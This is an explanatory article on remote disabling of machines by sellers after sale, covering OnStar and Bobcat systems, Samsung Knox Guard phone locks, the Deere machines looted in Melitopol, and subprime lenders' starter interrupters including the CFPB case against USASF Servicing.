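# Remote disabling of machines by their sellers after sale

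## What is remote disabling, and how does it work?

Remote disabling means stopping a machine, or one of its functions, from a distance after the seller has delivered it. Makers of cars, construction machines and phones sell products with this ability, and some dealers and lenders use it too. The best-known cases involve farm machines looted in Ukraine in 2022, cars bought on subprime loans, and Tesla cars that lost features after their sale. Some people have also proposed making AI chips that can be disabled remotely.

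On vehicles and heavy machines, remote disabling relies on telematics, the radio link and computer through which a machine reports its location and condition and receives messages. Manufacturers sell telematics mainly for looking after fleets. Caterpillar, for example, fits construction machines with a unit that connects to the electronic modules controlling the engine, hydraulics and transmission, and sends fuel use, working hours and fault codes to a web application. Because such a unit is already connected to the machine's controls, an operator can use it to send a stop command once the link carries messages in both directions.

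### One command from start to finish

OnStar, General Motors' subscription service for connected cars, describes its procedure for stolen cars in *Where Do You Think You're Going, Car Thieves?* The owner reports the theft to the police and gives OnStar the report number. An OnStar adviser then asks the police to confirm the number and that they consider the car stolen. OnStar does not proceed or share the car's location until they do. If the police instruct it, the adviser then sends a "remote ignition block", a signal that prevents the engine from starting the next time someone tries it. The adviser keeps the police informed of the car's location for 48 hours. Once the car is recovered, the police or the owner can ask OnStar to restore normal ignition remotely.

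In OnStar's procedure, only people can check whether the police report exists. The car's electronics can at most check whether a message came from a sender with the right credentials. Other operators require less. Bobcat, which makes small construction machines, relies on a login instead of the police. An owner who suspects unauthorised use can log into a web portal or an app, find the machine on a map and disable its engine with a few clicks, according to Heavy Equipment Guide's *Bobcat expands Machine IQ Remote Engine Disable/Enable to additional machines*.

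International rules on immobilizers give some idea of how a machine can check that a command is genuine. An immobilizer is a device that prevents a vehicle from driving away normally under its own power, whether or not it can be triggered from a distance. UN Regulation No. 162, which Pakistan's standards authority, PSQCA, reprints in its *Uniform Technical Prescriptions Concerning Approval of Immobilizers and Approval of a Vehicle* (2022), requires a remote control that releases an immobilizer to have at least 50,000 possible codes. It must also either use a rolling code, which changes after every use, or limit guessing to about 5,000 codes a day, so that trying all 50,000 takes ten days. The rule covers devices such as the driver's own remote control. A command from a distant server travels by another route, but there too, anyone who can guess or replay a valid message gets the same result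 as the legitimate sender.

The command to disable a machine must also reach it. OnStar sends its signal over the mobile phone network, and it lists many things that can break the link: missing coverage, hills, tall buildings, tunnels, weather, congestion, jamming, crash damage, and even a device the owner has plugged into the car's diagnostic port. Locating the car also requires a clear view of the GPS satellites. A stolen car in an underground garage may therefore be out of reach while it stays there. Caterpillar's machines can communicate by satellite as well as over mobile networks, which matters more on a remote building site than in a city.

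The last component carries out the command to disable the machine. The UN regulation allows an immobilizer to do this in two ways. It can disable at least two separate circuits that the vehicle needs in order to drive, such as the starter motor, the ignition or the fuel supply. This is the option for units added after manufacture, and for diesels. Or it can interfere, by code, with a control unit that the vehicle needs in order to run. The starter interrupter, which lets a lender prevent a financed car's engine from starting, is a simple device similar to the first kind.

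### Preventing a start, stopping a machine, removing a function

An ignition block doesn't affect a running engine. GM Canada's *About OnStar Stolen Vehicle Assistance* says it stops the engine from starting "once it has been turned off", so a thief can keep driving as long as the engine stays on. OnStar has a separate command for this situation, "stolen vehicle slowdown", with a stricter procedure. The adviser first confirms that police officers have the car in sight. If necessary, the adviser remotely flashes the car's lights and asks the officers whether they saw them flash, to avoid slowing the wrong car. The officers must also confirm that conditions are safe.

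A single Bobcat command prevents a machine from starting if its engine is off. If the machine is working, the command reduces its power without shutting off the engine, which Contractors Hotline describes as slowing to a near standstill.

A maker can also remove one function and leave the rest of the machine working, as Tesla did with features on cars it had already sold. It can do this with an over-the-air update (a software change sent to the machine by radio) or by changing a setting that the software reads, and neither method needs an extra switch in the wiring.

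Preventing a vehicle from starting is much safer than cutting its engine on the road. When the engine cuts out, the driver of a conventional car loses power assistance to the steering and, after a few presses of the pedal, to the brakes, and the car then stops in a lane of traffic. A car that won't start is already parked, though it may be in a bad place. The UN regulation accordingly forbids an immobilizer to engage while the ignition key is in the engine-running position. It makes exceptions for emergency vehicles and for vehicles whose engines drive mounted machinery, but only when the vehicle is stationary with its parking brake on. It also forbids an immobilizer to apply the brakes.

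OnStar's slowdown is meant to avoid the danger. In *OnStar to Stop Cars Remotely*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quoted Huber of OnStar as saying that the thief would lose control of the engine's power but the steering and brakes would still work. Schneier was not sure that the system was a good idea. PursuitResponse, a website on police pursuits, also describes a gradual loss of power that lets the driver pull over. This deals with the mechanical hazard, but somebody in an office is still slowing a car in traffic, relying on officers who can see it, which is presumably why the procedure requires so many confirmations.

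The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, came to a similar view about technology that would detect drunk drivers. Preventing the car from moving in the first place is likely to be effective, but stopping it in its lane could have serious unintended consequences, according to NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026). Under the American rule behind that work, which many people call a "kill switch", the decision would be made inside the car, so it is not remote disabling. PolitiFact quotes Jeffrey Michael, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, as saying that it "would have no outside control". Congress ordered the rule in 2021, but as of 2026 it was not in force because the regulator had issued no final version, according to Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027*.

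### What happens when the link is lost

OnStar and Bobcat both use a stop command, which means the machine runs unless it receives a message telling it to stop. The alternative is an expiring authorisation, where the machine stops unless someone renews its permission to run. Samsung's Knox Guard, software for businesses that sell phones on instalments or need to protect phones they own, shows why an operator might want to move from a stop command to an expiring authorisation.

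Knox Guard lets an administrator lock a phone when its buyer misses payments. The sample message in Samsung's *Knox Guard operational guide* includes the company's name, the reason for the lock and a request for payment. The lock is a stop command, and a phone that stayed off the network no longer received instructions from the server. Samsung's *Knox Guard 1.7 release notes* acknowledge that the software could not control such a phone.

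Samsung's answer was a timer inside the phone. The business chooses a period of between 3 and 200 days, and a phone that has been offline for that long locks itself, as Samsung's *Offline device lock* explains. A full-screen warning appears beforehand, and a user who connects after seeing it resets the timer. So the phone's permission to run lapses with time, and contact with the network renews it. (Offline licensing, a proposal for AI chips, would have the permission lapse after a set amount of work.)

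A machine that is disabled by a stop command keeps running if it loses its connection to the seller, which helps anyone trying to avoid the shutdown. If the machine instead relies on an authorisation that expires, losing the connection eventually stops it, whether the person holding it is a thief, a defaulter or a customer who is up to date on payments but has spent a month at sea. A 3-day authorisation could lock an honest customer's phone during a long hike, while a 200-day one gives someone who never intends to pay more than half a year of use. I don't think any period avoids both problems, so a business has to choose which one it would rather accept.

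The two designs also behave differently if the company's servers go down for good. Machines that wait for a stop command keep running, while each machine that needs renewal stops when its permission runs out, unless somebody else can renew it.

A phone that locks while offline also needs a way to be unlocked offline. The locked screen displays a challenge code, the user passes it to the carrier, and an administrator replies with a PIN for the user to type in. OnStar uses the same radio link to block and restore a car, so a blocked car that ends up outside coverage presumably stays blocked until someone moves it into range.

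A lock can disable functions that the operator did not mean to disable. Before version 1.7, a phone locked by Knox Guard could not display emergency broadcasts. Samsung changed this because some countries require them. An administrator's lock also blocks the camera, so Samsung warns businesses that customers cannot scan a QR code to make the payment that would unlock the phone.

### Who holds the switch

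The party that can send the command to disable a machine is often not the one that decides to send it. With OnStar, a manufacturer's service sends the signal, but the police decide. With Bobcat, the owner does both. Bobcat dealers who own rental machines can also stop one when a customer breaks the rental terms, so the operator may have no say. For phones, Samsung's *Knox Guard frequently asked questions* recommends the software to carriers, retailers, financial institutions and insurers, among others. Samsung supplies the software, and the lender or seller uses it to disable the phone.

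How long a seller can disable a machine also varies. When a business marks a phone's payments as complete, Knox Guard removes its policies and stops tracking the phone, although the change of status can take two days. By contrast, a manufacturer's technical ability to disable a machine can last as long as the machine's telematics unit works and a network carries its messages.

### Wrongful and missed disabling

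Any remote disabling system can fail in two ways. Missed disabling means not stopping a machine that the operator meant to stop. Wrongful disabling means stopping a machine that, under the operator's own rules, should have been left running. A lender who disables a car the day after a missed payment, as the contract allows, may be acting harshly, but this is not wrongful disabling as defined here.

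An example with invented numbers shows how the two compare. Suppose thieves take 1,000 machines in a year. The operator can reach 80% of them by radio, 95% of those obey the command, and on 90% of those the thieves do not bypass the mechanism:

1,000 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 684

Of 1,000 stolen machines, the system stops 684 and misses 316. Of those it misses, 200 are out of reach, 40 fail to carry out the command and 76 have a bypass. If the same operator also has one million machines in legitimate hands and wrongly stops 0.1% of them a year, because of errors such as mistyped serial numbers and unrecorded payments, that would add 1,000 wrongful stops. About 59% of all stops would then be wrongful.

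Improving the radio link would still leave this operator with more wrongful stops than correct ones. With every stolen machine in reach, correct stops would rise only to 855, and even a system that never missed a stolen machine would make 1,000, the same as the number of wrongful stops. Cutting the wrongful rate to 0.01% helps far more because it reduces wrongful stops to 100. Legitimate machines outnumber stolen ones by a thousand to one here, so a tiny error rate among them affects more machines than a large one among the stolen.

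Real figures for drunk-driving detection show the same pattern, although that technology is not remote. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warned that even 99.9% accuracy could mean millions to tens of millions of errors annually. A 0.1% error rate across all those trips would produce about 227 million errors, and the agency does not show how it calculated its lower range. Its report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. On those numbers, a detector that misjudged one sober trip in a thousand would stop more sober trips than there are episodes of impaired driving.

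Whether a system is worth having depends on how much harm each error does, as well as on the number of errors. An operator could reasonably accept 1,000 wrongful stops in order to immobilise 684 stolen excavators if each wrongful stop ends with a ten-minute phone call, but the same 0.1% is much harder to justify if each one leaves a farmer without a combine for a week of harvest. Much of the harm depends on how quickly the person at the machine can reach someone with the authority to turn it back on.

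## What happened to the Deere machines looted in Ukraine?

In the spring of 2022 Russian troops emptied Agrotek, a farm machinery dealership in Melitopol, a city in south-eastern Ukraine that they had occupied since early March. Agrotek sold tractors and combine harvesters made by the American company John Deere. The troops took 27 machines worth nearly $5 million and moved some of them to Chechnya, a Russian republic more than 700 miles away. According to an unnamed businessman, they could not start the combines there because someone had locked them remotely.

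Fylyppov and Lister reported the looting for CNN on 1 May 2022, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*. Their account of the machines seems to come from one businessman in the Melitopol area, whose name they withheld for his safety. He said the looting began with two combines, a tractor and a seeder, and that soldiers took everything else over the next few weeks. Rival groups of troops came, some in the morning and others in the evening. A camera recorded one of the lorries with a white "Z" painted on it, a mark that Russian forces used in the invasion. Some machines went only as far as a nearby village. GPS showed others travelling to the Chechen village of Zakhan Yurt, and by the time of the report they seemed to be idle at a farm near Grozny, the Chechen capital.

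It isn't clear how many of the 27 stolen machines were locked. CNN's report opens by saying that the thieves could not use any of the equipment, but the businessman spoke only of the harvesters that reached Chechnya: "they could not even turn them on, because the harvesters were locked remotely". A photo caption in *Russian Ag Equipment Theft Thwarted* (Reichenberger, 2022) describes only some of the equipment as disabled.

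### One witness and many retellings

Farming magazines, a car website and a Ukrainian news outlet repeated the story, but nearly all of them took it from CNN, so their coverage adds very little evidence for it. Farmers Weekly's *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022), for example, quotes the same unnamed contact as CNN in the same words.

Some details also changed in the retelling. Reichenberger says all 27 machines went to Chechnya, although CNN's source said that some stayed near Melitopol. Farmers Weekly also describes a video of looted Deere tractors, a sprayer and Claas combines (Claas is a German make) on lorries under police escort. The video's Ukrainian caption places the theft in the Donetsk region, while Melitopol is in neighbouring Zaporizhzhia. The trade magazine iVT International combined the two accounts and reported that the thieves had been unable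 to use either the Deere tractors or the Claas combines, a claim that nothing in CNN's report supports.

The German broadcaster DW found some evidence that doesn't depend on CNN's contact. Over the previous two months the dealer had posted several times on Facebook about the thefts, which included Deere harvesters and equipment made by the Swedish company Väderstad. Väderstad commented on the posts that the machines, presumably its own, had been remotely locked to stop them from working. The company is best known for seed drills and cultivators, which are pulled by a tractor and have no engine, so a lock on one of them would have to act on the implement's own controls.

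The theft is therefore well supported, but there is much less evidence that someone remotely locked Deere combines. CNN's source was in Melitopol and the combines were in Chechnya, so he must have learned what happened there from somebody else or inferred it from data the machines sent back. He may well have been right, and Väderstad's comment makes his account more plausible, but nobody has published a log, a photograph of a locked display or a statement from anyone who tried to start one of the combines.

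### Who locked them?

CNN's report doesn't identify who locked the machines, and The Drive (2022), a car website, noted at the time that other reports didn't either. Several writers named someone anyway. Farm Equipment (2022), an American trade magazine, credits the dealer, but its only cited source is the businessman in CNN's report. Telishevska, in *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, credits "the owners", which would also mean the dealer, Agrotek, since the machines were its unsold stock. *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* (2022), from the security publication CSO, attributes the shutdown first to "unidentified Ukrainians" and later to the dealership. It also quotes the writer and activist Cory Doctorow, who attributes it to Deere.

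Deere could have settled the matter, but it does not appear to have commented publicly on the Melitopol machines. Reichenberger asked major equipment manufacturers about the stolen machines, and The Drive asked Deere, but neither had received an answer when they published. Deere's statements about the war covered the safety of its employees and its withdrawal from business in Russia.

These answers may not conflict. Agrotek could have asked Deere to act, just as police decide when to use OnStar on a stolen car and a company adviser sends the signal. The difference still matters for security, because if any dealer could lock a machine, so could a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen password at any dealership. Reserving the function for a small team at the manufacturer would leave far fewer people to watch.

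Thieves took the machines before Agrotek had sold them, so whoever sent the command was not disabling a customer's machine. Nobody had to judge whether a customer had missed a payment or broken a contract, and the dealer presumably knew the serial numbers of its own stock, so wrongful disabling was unlikely. The Melitopol case is some evidence that a machine can be stopped from far away, but almost no evidence of how often a seller would stop the wrong customer's machine.

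### How could someone have stopped a combine in Chechnya?

One technical explanation in the press is VIN-locking, named after the vehicle identification number. According to *Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns*, the practice began in the car industry and allows only authorised technicians to enter the codes needed to work on a machine's internal network. A manufacturer can use it to tie a replacement part to a particular machine, so the part does not work until a technician has registered it.

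VIN-locking doesn't explain why a working combine wouldn't start. It controls who may repair or alter a machine, and it doesn't require a radio link. Something else must have locked the combine first. VIN-locking could then have made a remote lock harder to remove, since the combine might have rejected a new control unit if thieves replaced the locked one.

Two Deere documents list no command to stop a machine through JDLink, the telematics service that is the obvious candidate for how the looted machines were disabled. They are a 2016 operator's manual, *JDLink™ Modular Telematics Gateway 4G LTE, Service ADVISOR™ Remote, and Ethernet Switch*, and *MyJohnDeere™ Privacy Notice Annex A* (2018), which describes the service's features worldwide. The manual covers the gateway, a small computer with a mobile phone connection and a GPS receiver. An owner can draw a boundary on a map (a geofence)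 and receive an alert when the machine crosses it. The owner can also set a curfew and receive an email or text message when someone starts the machine outside permitted hours, but the machine keeps running.

John Deere's *JDLink™ Subscription Terms & Conditions* (2020) says the company may cut off the telematics service if it reasonably suspects abuse, which includes unauthorised use on a stolen device. That would end the data connection. An engine can run without it, but Agrotek could not have tracked its machines through JDLink.

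A software update is a more plausible way to disable the machines. John Deere's *Service ADVISOR™ Remote* describes a tool that lets dealers diagnose faults and send updates to a machine remotely. According to the John Deere manual, dealers can also use it to reprogram most of a machine's control units. In principle, a dealer could send software that stops the engine from starting. But the person in the cab has to accept the download and then start the installation, which can take up to 40 minutes. A thief would have had to do both, perhaps without understanding what the software did.

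The gateway's firmware is an exception, because Deere can update it without any action by the operator or the dealer. Deere therefore had at least one way to change software on a stolen machine without the thief's cooperation. The gateway is also connected to the machine's internal network, but the manual does not show whether altered gateway firmware could block the engine.

These descriptions for customers don't include a stop command, but that doesn't prove Deere lacked one in 2022. The manual was six years old by then, and Deere warns in it that it may not fully cover a product's functions. A manufacturer might also prefer to keep an anti-theft feature secret from thieves, although OnStar and Bobcat advertise theirs.

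The timing in CNN's account is at least compatible with the gateway's design. After someone switches a machine off, the gateway sleeps for up to seven days, connecting at scheduled times. It then hibernates and can neither send nor receive until someone turns the key. If the looters started the combines to load them onto lorries, the gateways would have woken up and could have reported their position for the next week, long enough for a journey of 700 miles. A command sent after that would not have arrived until somebody in Chechnya turned the key, and it would still have needed a mobile signal or the optional satellite unit. Crossing the border would not necessarily have cut the link, because John Deere's *ISG Telematic Subscription (JDLink™)* (2018) covers both Ukraine and Russia.

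The machines may also have been disabled without JDLink. Its terminals need a subscription to work, and Agrotek may not have activated one on every unsold machine. The dealer could have fitted its own trackers and immobilizers. DW wrote that someone had remotely activated anti-theft devices on the machinery, but did not specify who made the devices. An immobilizer that responds to the key could also have kept the machines from starting. Farmer's Weekly's *John Deere’s digital security* describes one, standard on several series of Deere tractors sold in the UK and Ireland, that lets any Deere tractor key turn in the ignition but starts the engine only for the right key. Nobody has reported that the Melitopol combines had this system, but someone who heard only that a stolen machine would not start could easily mistake a key immobilizer for a remote lock.

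A separate anti-theft device, or a Deere function missing from these documents, would each fit the businessman's account. VIN-locking on its own would not.

### What became of the machines?

Locking the machines did not get any of them back to Agrotek. CNN's source said that the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the protection, and that the thieves would make some money even if they sold the harvesters for parts. A new combine of the kind stolen was worth $300,000, and its tyres, axles and cutting equipment would still be useful to anyone with a similar machine, even if the electronics no longer worked.

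The consultants may have had existing tools and expertise to draw on. American farmers had been buying cracked Ukrainian versions of Deere's software, including its diagnostic programs, to repair their own tractors, so tools for working on Deere machines without the company's permission already existed in the region. Deere also still had dealers in Russia who knew its equipment. John Deere says it let their contracts lapse only in November 2022, about six months after the CNN report. Nobody has reported that any of these dealers helped.

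Whether the consultants succeeded is unknown. Web searches in English, Ukrainian and Russian turn up only retellings from May 2022 and no later report of where the machines went or whether anyone got them running. The wheat harvest in southern Russia begins in early summer, so on 1 May the thieves had not yet lost any harvesting time. If the consultants got the combines working by July, the lock cost the new users little more than the consultants' fee, but if they failed, it destroyed most of the machines' value to the thieves. The only evidence that remote disabling succeeded comes from the first few weeks, although the case is often told as a success.

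### Would the same power endanger farmers?

*Remote bricking of Ukrainian tractors raises agriculture security concerns* quotes Doctorow as arguing that the tool Deere used on the machines stolen from Melitopol is "potentially available to even moderately skilled hackers". He reasons that Deere chose to build kill switches into its equipment and has poor security, so an attacker who got into its systems could use the switches against farmers. Kevin Kenney, who campaigns for farmers' right to repair their machines, similarly argues that manufacturers' remote control over vehicle software leaves farmers and the food supply open to sabotage.

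John Fulton, a professor of agricultural engineering at Ohio State University, replied in the same article that hackers could do significant damage only by breaking into one of the big manufacturers. Even then, he said, they would have to attack farm by farm, which would be an inefficient way to bring down a country's agriculture. Fulton also approved of the ability to track and disable stolen equipment, because owners want a chance of getting it back.

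Doctorow's argument partly depends on the claim that Deere itself locked the machines with a switch it had built in, which nobody has established. If Agrotek used separate immobilizers, Melitopol is not evidence that Deere has such a switch. His broader concern doesn't depend on Melitopol, because an attacker who could install faulty software on tractors could stop them whether or not the manufacturer had designed a stop command. A later section covers research into how secure Deere's systems are.

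Whether attackers would have to go farm by farm, as Fulton claims, depends on how the software reaches each machine. The Deere manual supports him on the updates that dealers send to engine and other controllers, since each operator has to accept the download and start the installation. An attacker would need thousands of farmers to do this, though they might if the message looked like a routine update. The manual supports Doctorow on the gateway's own firmware, because Deere can install it without asking anyone. An attacker in control of that channel might reach many machines at once, but would also need a way to get from the gateway to the engine to stop them.

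The damage would also depend on the season and on how many farmers use the same make. Reichenberger cites a report that Deere had 35% of Ukraine's tractor market in 2014. An attacker could choose when to strike, and stopping even a modest share of those tractors for a week during planting could do more harm than a much larger attack in January. Fulton is probably right that destroying a country's agriculture this way would be hard, but a far smaller attack could still cause serious losses.

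The owner of the machines looted from Melitopol could track them to a village in Chechnya but had no way to get them back. Fulton's point about recovering stolen machines is sound for an ordinary theft, where the police can drive to the tracked location.

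## How do car lenders disable vehicles, and how often do they get it wrong?

American car lenders disable vehicles with a starter interrupter, a device wired into the car that lets the lender prevent the engine from starting. They use it mainly on cars bought with subprime loans, which go to people with poor credit. Nobody has published a rate at which lenders wrongly disable cars. The best evidence comes from a court case against USASF Servicing, a Georgia company that admitted wrongly disabling borrowers' cars at least 7,500 times.

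Unlike the dealer in Melitopol, a lender has to decide whether to disable each car based on a payment record that can change at any time.

### From the loan agreement to the start block

Many subprime loans require the buyer to accept a device that tracks the car, a former installer writes in The Truth About Cars' *How 'Buy Here Pay Here' GPS Tracking Devices Work* (2017). Some of these devices can also block the starter. Prices generally started below $100. Buyers often have little choice. Many go to "buy here, pay here" dealers, which sell older, high-mileage cars and lend the money themselves, and Atta-Krah (2016), in *Preventing a Boom from Turning Bust*, notes that customers with few other ways to borrow have weak bargaining power.

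F&I and Showroom's *Dealers and Lenders Use Starter-Interrupt Devices to Reduce Risk* (2004) describes early starter interrupters, for which the driver typed a code from the lender into a keypad on the dashboard. The code stopped working after a missed payment. Atta-Krah describes a later version in which the lender records each payment on the device maker's website, which generates a code for that car. The borrower enters the code on a small remote control, which allows the car to start until the next payment is due. If the lender's staff forget to issue a code, a borrower who has paid on time cannot drive.

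Other lenders send the car a stop command, as USASF seems to have done. A car is then wrongly disabled only if a person or software sends the command by mistake, or if someone sends it on purpose. In 2010, a former employee of a dealership in Austin, Texas, deliberately disabled customers' cars (covered in a later section).

The lender usually warns the borrower before blocking the starter. USASF's devices beeped for ten seconds every time the driver turned the car on or off. Some devices also flash lights, and some start beeping before the payment is due and become more persistent as the date approaches.

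If a payment doesn't arrive, the lender blocks the starter. A borrower with an emergency can typically get a code that lets the car start for another 24 hours. But Atta-Krah cites reports from borrowers that their codes did not work or that they could get only one a month.

If the borrower pays, the lender issues a new code or lifts the block remotely. A device with GPS also shows the lender where the car is, which makes repossession easier, although it can't locate a car at the bottom of a parking garage.

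About two million American vehicles had a starter interrupter in 2014, according to a New York Times figure repeated in WGBH's *Your car won't start. Did you make the loan payment* (2014). Tom Hudson, an industry lawyer, told WGBH that use had increased and spread to borrowers with somewhat better credit. Nobody appears to have published a newer count. Lenders still use the devices. In April 2026, Steve Levine of Ignite Consulting Partners wrote about a recent run of problems with them, in a commentary listed in Auto Remarketing's *‘Proactive’ efforts land Car-Mart another extension with lenders*.

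### What USASF admitted

USASF collected payments on loans from U.S. Auto Sales, an affiliated chain of buy-here-pay-here dealerships in the south-eastern United States. From at least March 2016, nearly all the cars had starter interrupters. In August 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces consumer lending law, sued USASF over its use of the devices and four other practices.

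According to the CFPB's *Complaint* (2023), USASF considered borrowers in default as soon as they missed a payment. Its procedure was to sound the warning tones for the first four days and disable the car once the payment was five days late. It was not supposed to do either if the borrower had promised to pay.

USASF admitted to the CFPB that it had disabled cars in error at least 7,500 times, breaking its own policy. In at least 5,200 of these cases, the borrower was not in default or had promised to pay. In at least another 1,500, USASF had explicitly promised the borrower that it would not disable the car. The complaint does not explain the remaining cases, which number up to about 800. It also doesn't separate borrowers who had paid from those who had only promised to, so it isn't clear how many of the 5,200 cases involved borrowers who were fully up to date.

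The company also admitted sounding warning tones in error more than 71,000 times, for borrowers who had made a payment or were not in default. Many of them heard the tones for four days, and in hundreds of cases they lasted longer. Borrowers had to contact USASF or the device's supplier to find out what was wrong.

USASF blamed programming errors, miscommunication between systems and human error, but there is no public breakdown of how many wrongful disablings each caused. The CFPB added that borrowers who had made an arrangement with USASF could not prevent its failures to update their accounts and pass the information on. For example, a borrower might call on the third day and promise to pay on Friday. If the employee agrees but the promise never reaches the system that sends commands, that system will disable the car on the fifth day as usual.

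Until December 2020, USASF had no formal process for flagging a payment or promise to pay that should have stopped a repossession, and until December 2021 it had no process for automatically telling the repossession company to hold off. The CFPB does not describe the equivalent process for starter interrupters, but a similar gap would explain many of the errors. More reliable devices would not have prevented those errors, because a starter interrupter that works perfectly will still strand a borrower who has paid if the lender's records are wrong.

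The 7,500 figure may also leave out some people who should have been able to drive. USASF charged borrowers twice for insurance at least 34,000 times, and in more than 5,800 instances it took over a year to correct the mistake. The CFPB says some borrowers became delinquent because of the extra charges and had their cars repossessed. USASF probably disabled some of those cars first, since it acted after five days of arrears, but the complaint doesn't show whether the 7,500 includes them. If the company counted only the cases where it disabled a car contrary to its own records, it would have missed every case in which its record of the debt was wrong.

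### Why these numbers give no error rate

The share of USASF's disablings that were wrongful can't be calculated because the CFPB did not publish how many times the company disabled a car in total. It would be 15% if the total were 50,000 and 1.5% if the total were 500,000. Both totals are hypothetical, and nothing in the court documents shows which is closer.

USASF wrongly disabled vehicles at least 7,500 times, or roughly 12 times per 100 borrowers. This rate assumes 64,000 borrowers, which is about how many people with loans serviced by USASF bought one of the dealer's add-on products between February 2017 and August 2021. The product covers part of the remaining loan if a car is written off. The true rate is probably lower, because USASF also had borrowers who didn't buy the product or who bought their cars outside those years. But it could be higher, because 7,500 is a minimum.

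This estimate doesn't show how many people were affected, since USASF may have disabled some borrowers' cars more than once. It also can't be applied to other lenders. The CFPB sued USASF because it had found serious problems there, and a lender with better records might make far fewer mistakes.

Failures to disable a car are even harder to measure. The CFPB's case concerned harm to borrowers, so the agency had no reason to count the cars that USASF meant to disable but couldn't. The case therefore provides no evidence of how reliably the devices stopped the cars of borrowers in default.

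### How the case ended

USASF filed for bankruptcy 23 days after the CFPB sued and never responded to the complaint. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2024) explains that a defendant who fails to respond admits the facts that the complaint properly alleges, so the numbers were never tested at trial. They are still fairly good evidence, because the main ones come from USASF's own admissions to the CFPB, and a company under investigation has little reason to exaggerate its errors.

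The court found USASF liable for all five practices in August 2024, but it did not accept the CFPB's first estimate of damages. The agency's own lawyers had put the harm at $500 for each wrongful disabling, $100 for each day of false warning tones and $5,000 for each wrongful repossession, and the judge wanted evidence that these amounts were representative. The CFPB then provided an expert on car finance, who called all three amounts conservative, and the court accepted them.

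In November 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order* (2024) put the damage from wrongful disabling at about $3.8 million and the damage from false warning tones at about $21.3 million. At $100 a day, the amount for tones represents roughly 212,500 days, or about three days for each of the 71,000 erroneous warnings. False tones therefore accounted for more than 80% of the compensation in the case. That share depends heavily on the $100 figure, which seems high for a ten-second noise, though a driver who has paid and hears it several times a day may reasonably fear that the car won't start the next morning.

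The final judgment was $32.6 million in relief for consumers and a $10 million penalty, according to the CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC*. Borrowers may receive much less, because the CFPB's claim in the bankruptcy is unsecured and it must share whatever money is left with other creditors. NIADA's *CFPB case ends with $42M penalty against USASF* reports that all 31 of the company's dealerships have closed. The errors went back to 2016, and the company was out of business by the time the court ruled on them.

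### Is a block kinder than a tow truck?

Atta-Krah collects news reports of lenders disabling cars, leaving drivers stranded in unsafe neighbourhoods and preventing parents from taking children to school or hospital. One woman was reportedly driving her ten-year-old daughter, who had asthma, to the emergency room when the lender shut off her car. Another, in Nevada, said her car shut down on the freeway.

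Lenders and device makers deny that the last two cases are possible. One lender said that its device could not shut off a moving car, and a manufacturer said that its products were designed only to prevent a start. A running engine doesn't need the starter motor, so blocking the starter can't stop it. But Hudson Cook, a law firm that wrote about the devices, claimed only that they can't disable a running car when the lender installs them properly. An installer who mistakenly connected one to the ignition or fuel supply might create the danger that the borrowers described. A car with a blocked starter would also fail to restart if it stalled for an unrelated reason, and its driver could easily conclude that the lender had stopped it. No device log has emerged to settle either woman's case.

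Stories of parked cars that wouldn't start are easier to believe than stories of engines cutting out on the road, because the devices are meant to stop a parked car from starting. Either can leave a parent with a sick child stranded and dependent on an emergency code that may not work.

Lenders can argue that disabling a car harms the borrower less than repossessing it. The borrower keeps the car and its contents, and can drive again as soon as the lender lifts the block, without having to retrieve the car from a storage yard. USASF's record supports this when one wrongful disabling is compared with one wrongful repossession. Some borrowers whose cars it wrongly repossessed went without them for up to 17 days, and others never got them back because the company had sold them. The court also accepted higher damages for a wrongful repossession ($5,000) than for a wrongful disabling ($500).

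However, the comparison assumes that the lender disables a car instead of repossessing it. USASF normally repossessed a car when payments were 60 days late but disabled it when they were five days late. A borrower who was ten days late therefore lost the use of a car they could have kept driving if USASF had relied only on repossession. Disabling replaces repossession only for borrowers who would otherwise have fallen 60 days behind, and their number depends partly on whether the threat of disabling makes people pay.

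Disabling a car remotely is also so cheap and quick that a lender can do it far more often than repossession, and make far more mistakes. The CFPB identified 82 wrongful repossessions by USASF and at least 7,500 wrongful disablings. Even at a tenth of the harm per case, the wrongful disablings did about seven times as much total damage by the court's figures. Some of that gap comes from USASF's poor record-keeping, but a careful lender that disabled cars after five days would still stop many more people from driving than one that waited two months and then repossessed the cars.

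### What the law allows

The main legal basis for disabling a financed car is section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every American state has adopted in some form. After a borrower defaults, the section lets the lender take possession of the collateral or, without removing it, "render equipment unusable". The lender can do this without going to court if it does not breach the peace.

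Hudson Cook argued that using a starter interrupter is not a repossession because it only renders the car unusable. But the Uniform Commercial Code's rule on rendering property unusable applies to "equipment". It usually concerns heavy machinery that would be expensive to move, and the Code's definition of equipment excludes consumer goods, such as a car bought for family use. A lender could argue instead that the wider power to take possession of a car includes the milder step of disabling it. But disabling would then look like a kind of repossession, and the lender would have to follow the rules that protect borrowers, including those on notice. When Atta-Krah wrote in 2016, no state court had directly decided whether the devices were legal.

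On either reading, section 9-609 gives a lender no right to disable a car before the borrower defaults. The loan contract usually matters just as much, because it helps determine what counts as a default. USASF could treat one missed payment as a default, while some states give borrowers more time.

Iowa's consumer protection officials said informally that a lender could use a starter interrupter if it did not block the car during the 10 days before a late borrower counts as in default, or during the following 20 days, when the borrower has a right to catch up. Connecticut has a statute on "electronic self-help", its term for disabling collateral electronically. The borrower must separately agree to it, and the lender must give at least 15 days' notice, explain the alleged breach and name a person the borrower can contact. USASF's five-day schedule would have been too fast for either state.

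Rules for emergencies are less definite. Connecticut forbids lenders to disable collateral if they have reason to know that doing so will cause substantial injury or harm to public health or safety. That should protect a borrower who has told the lender about a medical emergency, but it may not help one whose emergency begins after the car is disabled. Colorado prohibits disabling a car when immediate injury is reasonably foreseeable. A code that lets the borrower start the car in an emergency deals with this problem more directly than either rule, because the lender doesn't have to predict who will need the car.

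Officials in Wisconsin were much stricter and called the devices an unfair collection practice. Atta-Krah concluded that the legality of the devices was still unclear in more than half of the states, but that lenders were using them anyway.

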